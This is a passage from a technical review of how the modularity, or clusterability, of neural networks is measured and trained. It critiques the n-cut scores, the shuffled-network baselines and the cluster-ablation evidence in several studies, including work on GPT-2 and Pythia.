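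In language models, Golechha and colleagues score only the input and output matrices of the MLP layers, which contain a little under half of the parameters in the small version of GPT-2. The attention layers between them read from and write to the same activations, and their unscored matrices can mix all the clusters before the next MLP layer. Filan and colleagues' graph for convolutional networks also omits the input and the fully connected layers at the end. The graph for their eigenvalue penalty includes every weight, but they tested that penalty only on an MLP.

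Scoring every matrix with matching clusters prevents signals from bypassing the scored weights, but few tasks allow complete separation. If all the matrices in a classifier had $C=1$, the network would split into independent networks, and each class score could use only the pixels assigned to its cluster. Most image classes need information from the whole picture, so a practical design will usually leave some layers shared. Anyone who reports its score should say which layers are shared and what share of the weights the score covers.

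## Observation of ordinary training: spurious scores and shuffled networks

Some of the degenerate solutions constructed above also appear in networks not trained for clusterability. Filan and colleagues trained image classifiers in the usual ways and measured their n-cuts with 12 clusters. Their MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and were trained on either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing pictures in the same format. They trained each network for 20 epochs, then for another 20 with pruning that removed 90% of the weights.

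Some networks were trained without regularization, meaning measures against overfitting. Others used *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step, an *L1 penalty* on the sum of the absolute weights, or an *L2 penalty* (weight decay). All reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST, but their average n-cuts after pruning ranged from 8.3 to 10.1.

### Near-zero scores under weight decay

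MLPs trained with the L2 penalty sometimes had an n-cut close to zero. Filan and colleagues traced this to extremely unbalanced clusterings, in which small groups of neurons had almost no connection to the rest of the network. They retrained these networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero, because they felt the low values did not describe most of the network.

That judgement was reasonable, but retraining is a weak control because it removes only the cases that a person notices. With 12 clusters, the n-cut is near zero only if every cluster is almost cut off from the others, which requires 11 small groups, with the rest of the network as the twelfth cluster. A network with fewer detached groups gets an intermediate score that looks genuine.

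The effect could be large. Pruned MNIST networks trained without dropout had an average n-cut of 8.88 with 12 clusters. If such a network contained two tiny detached groups, and spectral clustering gave each its own cluster, only ten clusters would be left for the rest of the network. The n-cut would then be about 7.1, the average for ten clusters. With five detached groups it would be about 4.6, the average for seven. Even one group would lower the n-cut by roughly 0.9, more than dropout does (from 8.88 to 8.35).

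The published tables list n-cuts but not the volumes of the clusters, so they can't show whether this happened. Some results for small convolutional networks fit the pattern. On MNIST, networks with the L2 penalty had an n-cut of 8.05 before pruning, compared with 10.69 for networks without regularization. Pruning usually lowers the n-cut, but it raised the L2 networks' n-cut to 10.75. On Fashion-MNIST, their n-cut rose from 9.30 to 10.45. Small groups of neurons with tiny weights could explain both the low n-cut before pruning and the rise afterward, because they would lower the n-cut at first and then drop out of the graph when pruning deleted their weights. This is a guess, but a list of cluster sizes would confirm or refute it.

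Filan and colleagues also don't report the threshold they used or how many networks they replaced. A better control would be to apply the minimum cluster volume suggested earlier to all types of regularization and report how many networks failed.

### Comparing a network with its shuffled copies

As their main control in the same experiments, Filan and colleagues compared the trained networks with shuffled copies. They made 50 copies of each trained MLP and randomly rearranged the weights within each matrix. In convolutional networks, they rearranged the edges between channels instead. They then ran spectral clustering on every copy and computed its n-cut.

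They clustered each copy afresh, which is important. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, warn against comparing an algorithm's partition of a graph with a random partition of the same graph. The best partition of any graph has a $Q$ of at least zero, but the expected $Q$ of a random partition is below zero, so by that comparison nearly every graph would seem to have clusters.

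Two statistics summarize the comparison. The *p-value* estimates how often a shuffled network would score at least as well as the trained one. If none of the 50 copies does, the p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02, the lowest value possible with 50 copies. The *Z-score* is the number of standard deviations between the trained network's n-cut and the copies' average n-cut.

For pruned MNIST networks trained without regularization, the average n-cut was 8.88, while their shuffled copies averaged 9.18 with a standard deviation of 0.03. This gives a Z-score of about −10, and each of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all of its copies. But the difference is small in practical terms. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the probability that a randomly picked connection leaves its cluster, which is 74.0% for the trained networks and 76.5% for the copies. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*,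 the earlier version of this work, likewise calls trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, show how far the Z-score and the size of the effect can diverge. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, 1.4% below the 4.185 average of its shuffled copies. The copies varied so little that this difference was around 60 standard deviations. ResNet-18's n-cut was 7% below its copies' average, at 7.90 against 8.51, but this difference was only about two standard deviations.

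Shuffling keeps the number of zeros in each matrix, the sizes of the weights and the arrangement of the layers, so any part of the score that comes from these should also appear in the shuffled copies. For example, Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks failed to learn. Pruning lowered their n-cut from 10.29 to 9.34, but the shuffled copies scored 9.33, so sparsity explains the whole improvement. Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier built from parallel branches, had the lowest n-cut of the ImageNet models at 2.91. Its shuffled copies scored 2.94, so nearly all of its low score came from the architecture and the distribution of weights rather than from where training had put each weight.

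A stricter variant shuffles only the non-zero weights, which preserves the pattern of connections left by pruning. In representative MNIST and Fashion-MNIST examples, networks shuffled this way had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones but higher n-cuts than the trained network. Both the choice of surviving connections and the sizes of their weights therefore contribute to the score. The choice of connections made a particularly large difference in networks trained with dropout.

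### What shuffling does not detect

Shuffling breaks up detached groups, so a network that contains them scores lower than its shuffled copies. The network with two tiny detached groups would score about 7.1, while its shuffled copies would score about 9.2. It would pass the test with a Z-score of about −65, and the spurious clusters would look like a strong result.

The variant that shuffles only non-zero weights would help here if the groups were completely detached, because they would be detached in every shuffled copy too. It would not help with groups attached by very small weights. In an unpruned network, where hardly any weight is exactly zero, it is nearly the same as ordinary shuffling.

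Rescaling can also make a network look clustered when it is compared with shuffled copies. Suppose a network has 200 inputs, 200 hidden ReLU neurons and 200 outputs, and all its weights have size 1. Shuffling these sizes changes nothing, so the network scores the same as its copies. Suppose we then multiply the incoming weights of half the hidden neurons by 10 and divide their outgoing weights by 10, and do the reverse for the other half. The function stays the same, but the n-cut for two clusters falls to 0.02, as in the small example earlier. In the shuffled copies, the large and small weights are scattered evenly, and the n-cut is about 0.9. The test would therefore give overwhelming evidence of clusters that rescaling alone created.

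The test fails here because shuffling a matrix evens out the strengths of the neurons. *When are networks truly modular?* (Reichardt and Bornholdt, 2006) describes a comparison with randomized networks that keep the same degree distribution. This would not be enough for a neural network, because the hidden neurons in the example all have the same total degree. A baseline that kept each neuron's incoming and outgoing strengths separately would reproduce the rescaling and also score about 0.02, but normalizing the weights before shuffling would be simpler.

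### When the shuffled networks score too well

Comparing a network with shuffled copies of itself makes sense only if the copies fairly represent a network without clusters, and they don't when the network is trained with an L1 penalty. The table shows average n-cuts after pruning, with 12 clusters. VGG is a deeper convolutional network that Filan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network and regularization | Trained | Shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
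|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST, none | 8.88 | 9.18 ± 0.03 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP on MNIST, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 ± 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP on MNIST, L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 ± 0.08 | 3 of 5 |
| MLP on MNIST, L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 ± 0.33 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, none | 8.13 | 3.60 ± 0.21 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 ± 0.21 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, L2 | 8.70 | 1.73 ± 0.22 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, L1 | 4.70 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0 of 5 |

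The shuffled copies of the L1 VGGs have by far the best n-cut in the table. On average, only 6% of a cluster's edge strength leaves the cluster. These copies can't have functional modules, because their weights are in random order and they no longer perform the task, so their good n-cut must come from something unrelated to function.

This probably happens because an L1 penalty makes most weights tiny and leaves a few large ones. Suppose three successive weight matrices between layers of 256 neurons have 64 strong weights each, and all other weights are negligible. After shuffling, a strong weight in the middle matrix has about a $(255/256)^{254}\approx0.37$ chance of sharing no neuron with another strong weight. About 24 of the 64 strong weights will therefore each connect an isolated pair of neurons. Each pair is a nearly perfect cluster by the n-cut measure, and dividing the network into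 11 of these pairs plus everything else is enough to give a score close to zero.

Such a pair would be useless in a working network, since the signal would reach a neuron and go almost no further. Training instead lines up the strong weights into paths from the inputs to the outputs. The network needs these paths to work, and because they share neurons, it is harder to cut than its shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues don't report which clusters the algorithm found in the shuffled L1 networks, but isolated pairs or similarly small groups would explain the numbers.

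Network scientists have long known that random graphs can appear modular. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same probability of a connection. With 200 nodes and a probability of 2%, such a graph has about 400 edges. If we divide the nodes into seven equal groups at random, each group will have about 8 internal edges. But there are so many possible divisions that one usually exists with about 36 internal edges per group. Its graph modularity is

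$$Q\approx\frac{7\cdot36}{400}-\frac17\approx0.49$$

This is almost the same as the 0.50 for a graph of two equal halves with no edges between them, although this graph has no structure.

The effect is strongest in sparse graphs. McDiarmid and Skerman survey proofs that the best $Q$ of a large random graph approaches 1, its upper limit, if nodes have about one connection or fewer on average. Above that, it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the average number of connections, so quadrupling the connections halves it. Guimerà and colleagues had estimated a somewhat faster decline. These theorems are about graphs without layers or varying edge strengths, so their numbers don't apply to neural networks. But they are consistent with the L1 results, since a graph with a few strong edges and many negligible ones behaves like a sparse graph.

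Guimerà and colleagues conclude that a network's modularity must always be compared with that of a random graph. The L1 networks show that this comparison can be too strict. If a VGG had 12 real modules and each sent only 10% of its edge strength to the others, its n-cut would be 1.2, which is still worse than the 0.74 of the shuffled copies. A worse score than the shuffled copies therefore doesn't rule out modules. A fairer test would exclude tiny clusters from both the trained network and the copies, for example with a minimum volume or with the weak added edges that Zhang and Rohe analysed.

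The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. Among the pruned VGGs, those trained with the L1 penalty have the lowest n-cut and so the highest absolute clusterability, but relative to their shuffled copies, they are far less clusterable than those trained with dropout.

### Two clusters, and a split by depth

With two clusters instead of 12, the difference between trained and shuffled networks disappeared. Filan and colleagues tested 40 pruned MLPs this way, and none was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled copies. On MNIST without dropout, the trained networks had an average n-cut of 0.333 and the copies 0.330. On Fashion-MNIST with dropout, both averages were 0.312. Filan and colleagues conclude that their results hold as long as the number of clusters is not too small.

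A simple calculation suggests what the two clusters were. The networks have layers of 784, 256, 256, 256, 256 and 10 neurons. Suppose that the average size of a weight is the same in every matrix, so that we can use the number of weights as a measure of edge strength. The first matrix has 200,704 weights, each of the next three has 65,536, and the last has 2,560. Now cut the network between its first two hidden layers. The inputs and the first hidden layer form one cluster, with a volume of 2 · 200,704 + 65,536 = 466,944. The other layers form the second, with a volume of 332,800. The n-cut is

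$$\frac{65{,}536}{466{,}944}+\frac{65{,}536}{332{,}800}\approx0.337$$

This is very close to the measured values. Cutting one layer later gives 0.43, and every other cut between layers gives more than 1. Splitting each layer in half to form two parallel modules gives 1 if the weights have no further structure. Two parallel modules of equal volume would score 0.333 or lower only if no more than a sixth of the edge strength ran between them.

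A split by depth would also explain why shuffling made no difference. The n-cut of such a split depends only on the total strength of each matrix, which doesn't change when the weights within the matrix are rearranged. A trained network and its shuffled copies would therefore have the same score, apart from small differences caused by neurons that lose all their weights or that the algorithm assigns to the other side.

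The same idea fits the scores of untrained networks with more clusters. Divide the front part of the network into $a$ equal groups at random and the back part into $b$, with $a+b=k$. In the front part, 86.0% of the volume belongs to edges that stay within that part. Each of its groups keeps $1/a$ of this, so the $a$ groups together contribute $a-0.860$ to the n-cut. In the back part the share is 80.3%, and the total is

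$$(a-0.860)+(b-0.803)\approx k-1.66$$

For 4 clusters this gives an n-cut of 2.34, and for 12 clusters 10.34. The untrained networks in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45 with 4 clusters, and those of Filan and colleagues had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 with 12. Dividing the whole network at random without splitting it by depth would give $k-1$, or 3 and 11. Two common ways of choosing the starting weights make the first layer's weights smaller than the others, but this raises the predicted n-cuts by less than 0.1.

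This does not prove that spectral clustering split the network by depth, since different partitions can have the same n-cut and the average weight size varies between layers. Counting how many neurons from each layer are in each cluster would show whether it did. If so, the two clusters are successive stages of one computation, and switching off either would ruin the classification of every digit, even though an n-cut of 0.333 seems good.

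Shuffling does correct for this at higher values of $k$, because the copies have the same layers and can be split by depth in the same way. Absolute n-cuts are uncorrected and depend on layer widths, so they are not comparable between architectures.

### Does relative clusterability track function?

If a network scores as more clusterable than its shuffled copies and has no detached groups or rescaling, training has arranged its weights in clusters. Training may have done this because different clusters compute different things. Filan and colleagues tested this possibility indirectly by varying the task.

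The "halves" datasets put two narrow images side by side. In one version, both images show the same class, such as two different handwritten 3s, and the network has to name that class. In the other, the classes are independent, and the network has to add their numbers and give the last digit of the sum. The sum requires information from both halves, and a network could process each half separately before combining the results. If clusters reflect this division of work, networks trained on sums should be more clusterable than networks trained on matching images.

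| Dataset (pruned networks) | Trained | Shuffled copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same class | 8.92 | 9.04 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, sum | 8.46 | 9.18 | 0.72 |
| Fashion-MNIST, same class | 8.45 | 8.80 | 0.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, sum | 8.64 | 9.05 | 0.41 |

Relative to their shuffled copies, the networks trained on sums were indeed more clusterable, by a wide margin on MNIST and a narrow one on Fashion-MNIST. But on Fashion-MNIST their absolute n-cut was worse. The sums were also much harder to learn, with about 72% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST compared with 94% for the same-class version, so the two tasks differ in more than whether they can be divided. The paper doesn't report whether the left and right halves of the image ended up in different clusters, which would be easy to check because the pixels are nodes in the graph.

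The evidence from convolutional networks was weaker. These networks respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, so Filan and colleagues put the two images in separate colour channels. Networks trained on sums were again somewhat more clusterable, but after pruning, none of the 20 networks in the experiment was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies.

Another task fitted the prediction well. MLPs received two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and had to compute 512 polynomials. These were all sums of the same few terms, such as $x^2$ or $xy^2$, so a network could compute each term once and then combine them. After pruning, the five networks trained without regularization had an n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffled copies, and all five had a lower n-cut than every copy. The difference is larger than for any image task in the table above.

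The experiments with random labels are evidence against a close link between clusterability and function. When Filan and colleagues reduced the noise dataset to 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorized the labels, and all ten scored as more clusterable than every one of their shuffled copies. Their average n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for the copies, a larger difference than for ordinary MNIST digits. Networks trained on the full 60,000 noise images never learned the labels, and none scored as more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies, even after 1,000 epochs.

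Filan and colleagues infer that clusterability is a by-product of learning or memorization, not of gradient descent itself. That seems right, but it also means that a network can be relatively clusterable when its task has no natural parts. Random images with random labels have no strokes, shapes or sub-problems for a cluster to specialize in. Different clusters may still have memorized different images or classes, which would be a kind of functional separation, but nobody tested this by switching clusters off.

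A network can also generalize without being relatively clusterable. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, ten MLPs trained without dropout on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 reached 42% accuracy on new images, about four times chance. With four clusters, only one of them was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled copies, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. In the same paper, all ten networks that memorized random labels were more clusterable than all of their shuffled copies.

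A prediction about mixed datasets also failed. Filan and colleagues combined MNIST with LINES, a set of images with vertical lines that the network has to count. If different regions of a network handle different types of input, a network trained on the mixture should have a lower n-cut than networks trained on either dataset alone. Without dropout, the n-cut for the mixture was 7.96, between 7.36 for LINES and 8.88 for MNIST. It rose to 8.26 when the two datasets had separate classes, with lines in the first five and digits in the last five. Separate regions should have been easiest to form in that case, because the two types of input shared no outputs.

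This evidence also has weaknesses. LINES is an artificial dataset, and networks trained on it with dropout scored 91% on the training images but only 30% on new ones. The paper also gives no shuffled baselines for the mixtures, so the results concern only absolute clusterability. Still, the results contradicted a direct prediction about function.

### Near-copies of neurons under dropout

Dropout improved the n-cut of pruned MLPs more consistently than any other kind of regularization. This was unexpected because dropout randomly removes neurons during training, which tends to make each neuron depend on many others and should blur the boundaries between clusters.

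Lange and colleagues found a similar effect with a different method and offered an explanation. They trained 270 MLPs on MNIST with various strengths of L1, L2 and dropout regularization, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. For each hidden layer, they built a graph from the similarity between neurons rather than from the weights. Edges were strong between neurons that did similar things, such as those whose activations rose and fell together across the test images. They used eight similarity measures and searched for the partition with the highest $Q$.

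Lange and colleagues had predicted that dropout would lower $Q$ by spreading functions over many neurons. Instead, it raised $Q$ more than other kinds of regularization, especially for measures based on how neurons respond to inputs. $Q$ can rise because a layer divides into more clusters, or because the neurons within each cluster become more alike. The effective number of clusters hardly changed, so they concluded that neurons in the same cluster had become near-copies. If dropout switches one copy off, another still supplies the same information. They note that this redundancy has little to do with what people normally mean by a module.

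A calculation by Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, shows why copies pay off. They consider a network with one output, squared error as the loss and dropout in the last hidden layer. On average, dropout then acts like an extra penalty on the squares of the individual neurons' contributions to the output. If each neuron stays on with a probability of one half, the penalty for one example is

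$$\frac12\sum_j (v_jh_j)^2$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ its outgoing weight. A single neuron that contributes 10 to the output incurs a penalty of 50. Ten neurons that contribute 1 each produce the same output with a penalty of only 5. To share a contribution in this way for every input, the neurons have to respond to inputs in the same way.

In their experiments, the incoming weights of neurons lined up in a few directions under dropout, even with starting weights that normally prevent this. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) reports that dropout significantly increased redundancy in hidden layers when networks learned logic-gate tasks.

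Near-copies can also form without dropout. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes the same grouping in networks with small starting weights and no dropout. It also reports this grouping in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, though much less in the first.

Lange and colleagues suggest that near-copies may also explain why dropout makes weight graphs more clusterable. The first example in this reference, with weights of size 3 inside clusters and 1 between them, shows how this could happen. Its n-cut of 0.5 is not remarkable for a network with only eight weights, because six of the 36 ways to rearrange the sizes within the two matrices allow it.

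Suppose we now replace every input, hidden neuron and output with 100 copies, and divide the weights by 100 so that the copies together compute the same values. The n-cut is still 0.5, because each share of the edge strength is unchanged. But shuffled versions of this wide network mix large and small weights evenly, and their n-cuts are above 0.9. Duplication alone has turned an unremarkable score into one that no shuffled network will match, even though the jobs are no more separate than before and a quarter of the edge strength still runs between the clusters.

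This mechanism could explain the effect of dropout on relative clusterability, but whether it does is an open question. Lange and colleagues measured similarity within single layers of unpruned networks, whereas Filan and colleagues clustered the weights of whole networks and saw the clearest effects after pruning. Near-copies due to dropout also can't explain why networks trained without dropout score as more clusterable than their shuffled versions.

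This explanation would be straightforward to test. Xu and colleagues point out that two ReLU neurons can be merged without changing the function if their incoming weights and biases point in the same direction. If the second neuron's incoming weights and bias are $\alpha$ times the first's, the merge multiplies the second's outgoing weights by $\alpha$ and adds them to the first's. Researchers could merge all near-copies in a network trained with dropout, check that its accuracy stays the same, and compare the smaller network's clusterability with that of its own shuffled copies. If duplication caused the high relative clusterability, most of the difference between the network and its shuffled copies should disappear.

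## Experiments that train networks to be clusterable

Ordinary training makes networks only slightly more clusterable than their shuffled copies, so researchers have trained networks for clusterability directly. This improved clusterability scores a great deal, but only some of the experiments tested whether the clusters had separate functions.

### The eigenvalue penalty

Filan and colleagues tried their eigenvalue penalty on the small MLP described earlier, which classified shrunken MNIST digits. They kept the network small because computing eigenvalues was slow, although they later found that a coding problem caused most of the delay. They trained ten networks with the penalty and ten without, for ten epochs and then ten more with pruning. They measured the n-cut with 12 clusters.

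| Networks | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Beat all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, no penalty | 10.02 | 10.04 ± 0.03 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Unpruned, penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 ± 0.23 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Pruned, no penalty | 7.11 | 7.43 ± 0.12 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Pruned, penalty | 5.51 | 6.31 ± 0.20 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues write in their summary that "little accuracy is lost" and that the penalty makes networks more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms. The table doesn't show all three results for either the unpruned or the pruned networks. The unpruned networks kept their accuracy but became less clusterable relative to their shuffled copies. The pruned networks became more clusterable on both measures, but their test error rose from 6.6% to 10.4%.

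The penalty lowered the n-cut by 1.09 in the unpruned networks and by 1.90 in their shuffled copies, so shuffling a network's weights usually improved its score. If the weights within each matrix are evenly mixed, a five-layer network has a 12-cluster n-cut of at least 10, however strong or weak each matrix is, so a division by depth can't explain why the copies scored so well. The penalty must have made the weights within matrices much more uneven in size, which is also the likely reason the shuffled L1 networks scored so well. As with the L1 networks, a network that scores worse than its shuffled copies may still have clusters, but the unpruned networks provide no evidence that the penalty arranged the weights any better than chance.

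With the penalty, the n-cut of the pruned networks was on average 0.80 lower than that of their copies, compared with 0.32 lower without it. But the penalty lowered the n-cut of the pruned networks by 1.60 and that of their copies by 1.12, so about 70% of the improvement does not depend on which neurons the weights connect.

Filan and colleagues don't report how large the clusters were. This matters because the tiny detached groups discussed earlier satisfy the penalty and also lower the n-cut. Detaching one useless pair of neurons per network would lower the n-cut of an unpruned network from about 10.0 to about 9.0, so it could account for nearly all of the improvement to 8.93. The penalty did more to the weights than detach a pair, since the shuffled copies changed too, but the cluster volumes would show whether any larger part of the network had separated.

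### Clusters from random tags

Filan and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute and changes only the starting weights. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random. They multiplied weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6, then trained the network as usual. About a tenth of the weights between hidden layers join neurons with the same tag, so the average size of a weight stays the same (0.1 · 4.6 + 0.9 · 0.6 = 1).

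| Pruned MLPs | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary start | 8.88 | 9.18 | 98.4% |
| MNIST, random tags | 5.75 | 9.20 | 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary start | 8.69 | 9.03 | 89.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random tags | 6.27 | 9.07 | 89.3% |

Accuracy hardly changed, and every network with tags scored as more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled copies. On MNIST, the average difference was 3.45, or about 90 standard deviations. No other network in the paper had as large an advantage over its copies, including those trained on tasks that Filan and colleagues designed to encourage modules.

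Yet the tags have nothing to do with digits or clothes. Filan and colleagues drew them before the network had seen any data, and a network with these tags would pass the shuffle test without any training. To estimate its n-cut, let the inputs and the first hidden layer form two clusters, and let the other three hidden layers form ten, one for each tag. The first two clusters contribute about 2 − 0.86, as in the earlier estimate for untrained networks. Each of the others keeps about 36% of its volume inside, so

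$$\text{n-cut}\approx(2-0.86)+10\,(1-0.36)\approx7.5$$

Shuffling would raise this to about 10.3. After training but before pruning, the MNIST networks with tags had an average n-cut of 8.72. So training seems to have weakened the clusters that the tags created, unless spectral clustering missed the best partition.

Pruning then made the groups more distinct again, probably because it removes the smallest weights and the tags had made most weights between groups small. If training had left the weights between hidden layers unchanged, about four-fifths of those that survived pruning would connect neurons with the same tag, compared with a tenth by chance.

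Passing the shuffle test therefore shows that the weights are arranged non-randomly, but not that learning the task arranged them that way. This distinction hardly matters for ordinary networks, because their starting weights are random and any arrangement has to come from training. When researchers build clustering into the starting weights or the training objective, passing the test mostly confirms that their intervention worked.

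The random tags might still have led to separate functions, because neurons with the same tag start out strongly connected, which could have made it easier for each group to specialize during training. Filan and colleagues didn't switch off any clusters in these networks, and they don't report whether the final clusters matched the tags. Another useful control would be to train tagged networks on random labels. If they became just as clusterable, the score would not depend on the structure of the task.

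The method worked less well in convolutional networks. Small CNNs with tags were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies before pruning, but only by about 0.1, and none were after pruning. VGG networks with tags were never more clusterable than all their copies. Filan and colleagues conclude that they failed to induce clusterability in CNNs. However, they used a weaker intervention on these networks. They multiplied weights between groups by 0.8 and weights inside groups by 2.8, a ratio of 3.5 instead of 7.7, so the architecture may not be the only reason for the failure.

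### Training on the within-cluster fraction

Golechha and colleagues did test whether clusters specialize in function, and their main claim changed across versions of the work. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) reported that clusters specialized in particular image classes. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, February 2025) extended this claim to language models. In July 2025, Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 preprint. The July version of the second paper, now called *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reported that clustered networks were no more specialized than ordinary ones.

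The objective also changed between the 2024 and 2025 versions. In 2024, the network trained normally for one epoch, spectral clustering divided a layer into four clusters, and the network then trained for ten more epochs with the clusterability objective, reaching a score of 0.99. But the formula printed in that paper adds up the weights without squaring them or taking absolute values, so positive and negative weights between clusters can cancel. If two weights inside clusters are both 1, and two weights between clusters are 5 and −5, the formula gives 2/2 = 1, a perfect score for a layer dominated by connections between clusters. The code may have used absolute values. The 2025 versions square the weights, which prevents cancellation, and fix four equal clusters in advance.

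The reward for clustering was much larger than the reward for learning the task. The February version gives the clustering weight $\lambda$ as 40 in the text and 20 in the table of settings. Raising $C$ from 0.25 to 0.99 lowers the total loss by about 30 with the first value and 15 with the second, whereas a classifier that starts by guessing among ten classes can lower its task loss by at most 2.3. A network can also raise $C$ without learning anything about the images. The clusters may therefore have formed before the network had learned any functions to divide between them, although Golechha and colleagues write that starting the clustering later made no difference to their results.

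The researchers also applied the objective to a range of models other than image classifiers. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 perfectly while its components became completely clusterable. A frequency analysis of its embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers, looked much like that of an ordinary network, which suggests that both learned the same algorithm. That algorithm combines evidence from several frequencies, so each cluster could have handled different ones. This would be a real division of labour, but the paper doesn't report whether it happened.

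They fine-tuned two language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m, on text from Wikipedia. In GPT-2, they trained individual matrices until $C$ stopped rising or performance began to drop. Except in the first layer, the matrices that feed into the MLP layers reached higher scores than the matrices that lead out. The most striking results are for Pythia-70m after two epochs of fine-tuning. The last column is an estimate that assumes all weights inside clusters are one size and all weights between clusters are another.

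| Clusters | $C$ before | $C$ after | Edge strength still between clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 28% |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 33% |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 39% |

With four clusters, $C$ rose from 0.24, about chance level, to 0.97. But if the weights between clusters are all of similar size, each is about 11% as large as a weight inside a cluster. There are three times as many of them, so together they would make up about a quarter of the total edge strength. With eight clusters and almost the same $C$, their share would be nearly two-fifths. The share is lower if most of these weights are zero and only a few are large.

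Rescaling probably contributed little to these scores. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU neurons, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and rescaling a GELU neuron changes its function. Layer normalization still allows some rescaling, because multiplying one of its gains by a number and dividing the corresponding weights in the next matrix by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. But this rescales only the matrix's inputs, so it can't raise $C$ above the share of the most clustered input. Fine-tuning must have made many of the weights between clusters much smaller relative to the weights within them.

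### Switching clusters on and off in the image classifier

To test for specialization, Golechha and colleagues measured accuracy on each CIFAR-10 class under their ON and OFF interventions. In the 2024 and February 2025 versions, they reported that individual clusters had learned nearly complete circuits for some classes. One cluster could recognize ships by itself, and another could recognize trucks. A third was necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer. In the February version, they also speculated that the ship cluster helps with airplanes and birds because all three have a pointed front.

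The intact network classified more than 95% of the images in each class correctly. Networks with a single convolutional layer normally achieve far lower accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images, so this is presumably training accuracy. If so, the ablations may partly show where the network stored memorized images.

Accuracy by class can also be misleading when most of a layer is turned off, because it counts only the images that belong to the class. If the remaining cluster made the network output "deer" every time, accuracy would be 100% for deer and zero for everything else. The cluster would seem sufficient for recognizing deer, even though the network couldn't distinguish a deer from a truck. Reporting how often the network outputs each class would reveal this.

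The biggest problem was that these two versions showed no ablations of an unclustered image classifier. Four clusters, ten classes and two kinds of ablation give 80 accuracy values, and a few of them will stand out in any network. Suppose that each class depends mainly on four of the 64 neurons, and that these neurons are scattered at random over four clusters of 16. The probability that at least three of the four fall in the same cluster is

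$$\frac{4\binom{16}{4}+4\binom{16}{3}\cdot48}{\binom{64}{4}}\approx0.18$$

With ten classes, about two would seem to have their own cluster by chance.

The July 2025 version compared clustered and unclustered models, and the results did not support the claim of added specialization. Rossigneux and Haroun likewise write that the clusters don't reliably become more specialized than those of ordinary networks. The ablations in the earlier versions may have been accurate, since one cluster can matter more for ships and another for trucks. But ordinary networks show such differences too, so the differences are not evidence that raising $C$ separates functions.

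### Two readings of the GPT-2 ablations

The February version did include a comparison for GPT-2. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned one model with the clusterability objective and another without it, on the same text and for the same number of epochs. They divided both into four clusters and selected the predictions that the intact model got right. They then left only one cluster on at a time and checked whether each prediction was still correct.

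The paper plots the results by a number from 1 to 4, which the main text and an appendix explain in nearly opposite ways. In the main text, it is the number of clusters that a prediction needs. Most of the clustered model's predictions had a value of 1 or 2, so by this definition they would need only one or two clusters, which would suggest specialization. The appendix, which describes how the researchers calculated the number, defines it as the number of clusters that fail when left on alone. A value of 1 then means that one cluster fails and each of the other three succeeds by itself.

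The appendix is the more reliable guide because it describes the procedure step by step. Under its definition, low values are a sign of redundancy, because several clusters can each make the same prediction on their own.

For about 30% of the unclustered model's predictions, no single cluster was enough, compared with about 1% for the clustered model. Training on $C$ evidently made the model cope better with losing three of its four clusters, which may be useful in itself. But single clusters were sufficient for these predictions without being necessary, so the result isn't evidence that the clusters are functionally separate.

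Another possibility is that the clusters contributed little to these predictions. In a transformer, the skip connections and attention layers keep working when MLP clusters are switched off. Fine-tuning may have made the model rely less on its MLP layers, since the objective restricted their weights but not the attention weights. Every cluster would then pass the test just because the rest of the model could make the predictions without any of them. Switching off all four clusters at once would settle this, but the paper describes no such test.

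The July version added a Gemma model to the comparison. The results for Gemma also did not show that training for clusterability had made the clusters more specialized.

### Smaller circuits

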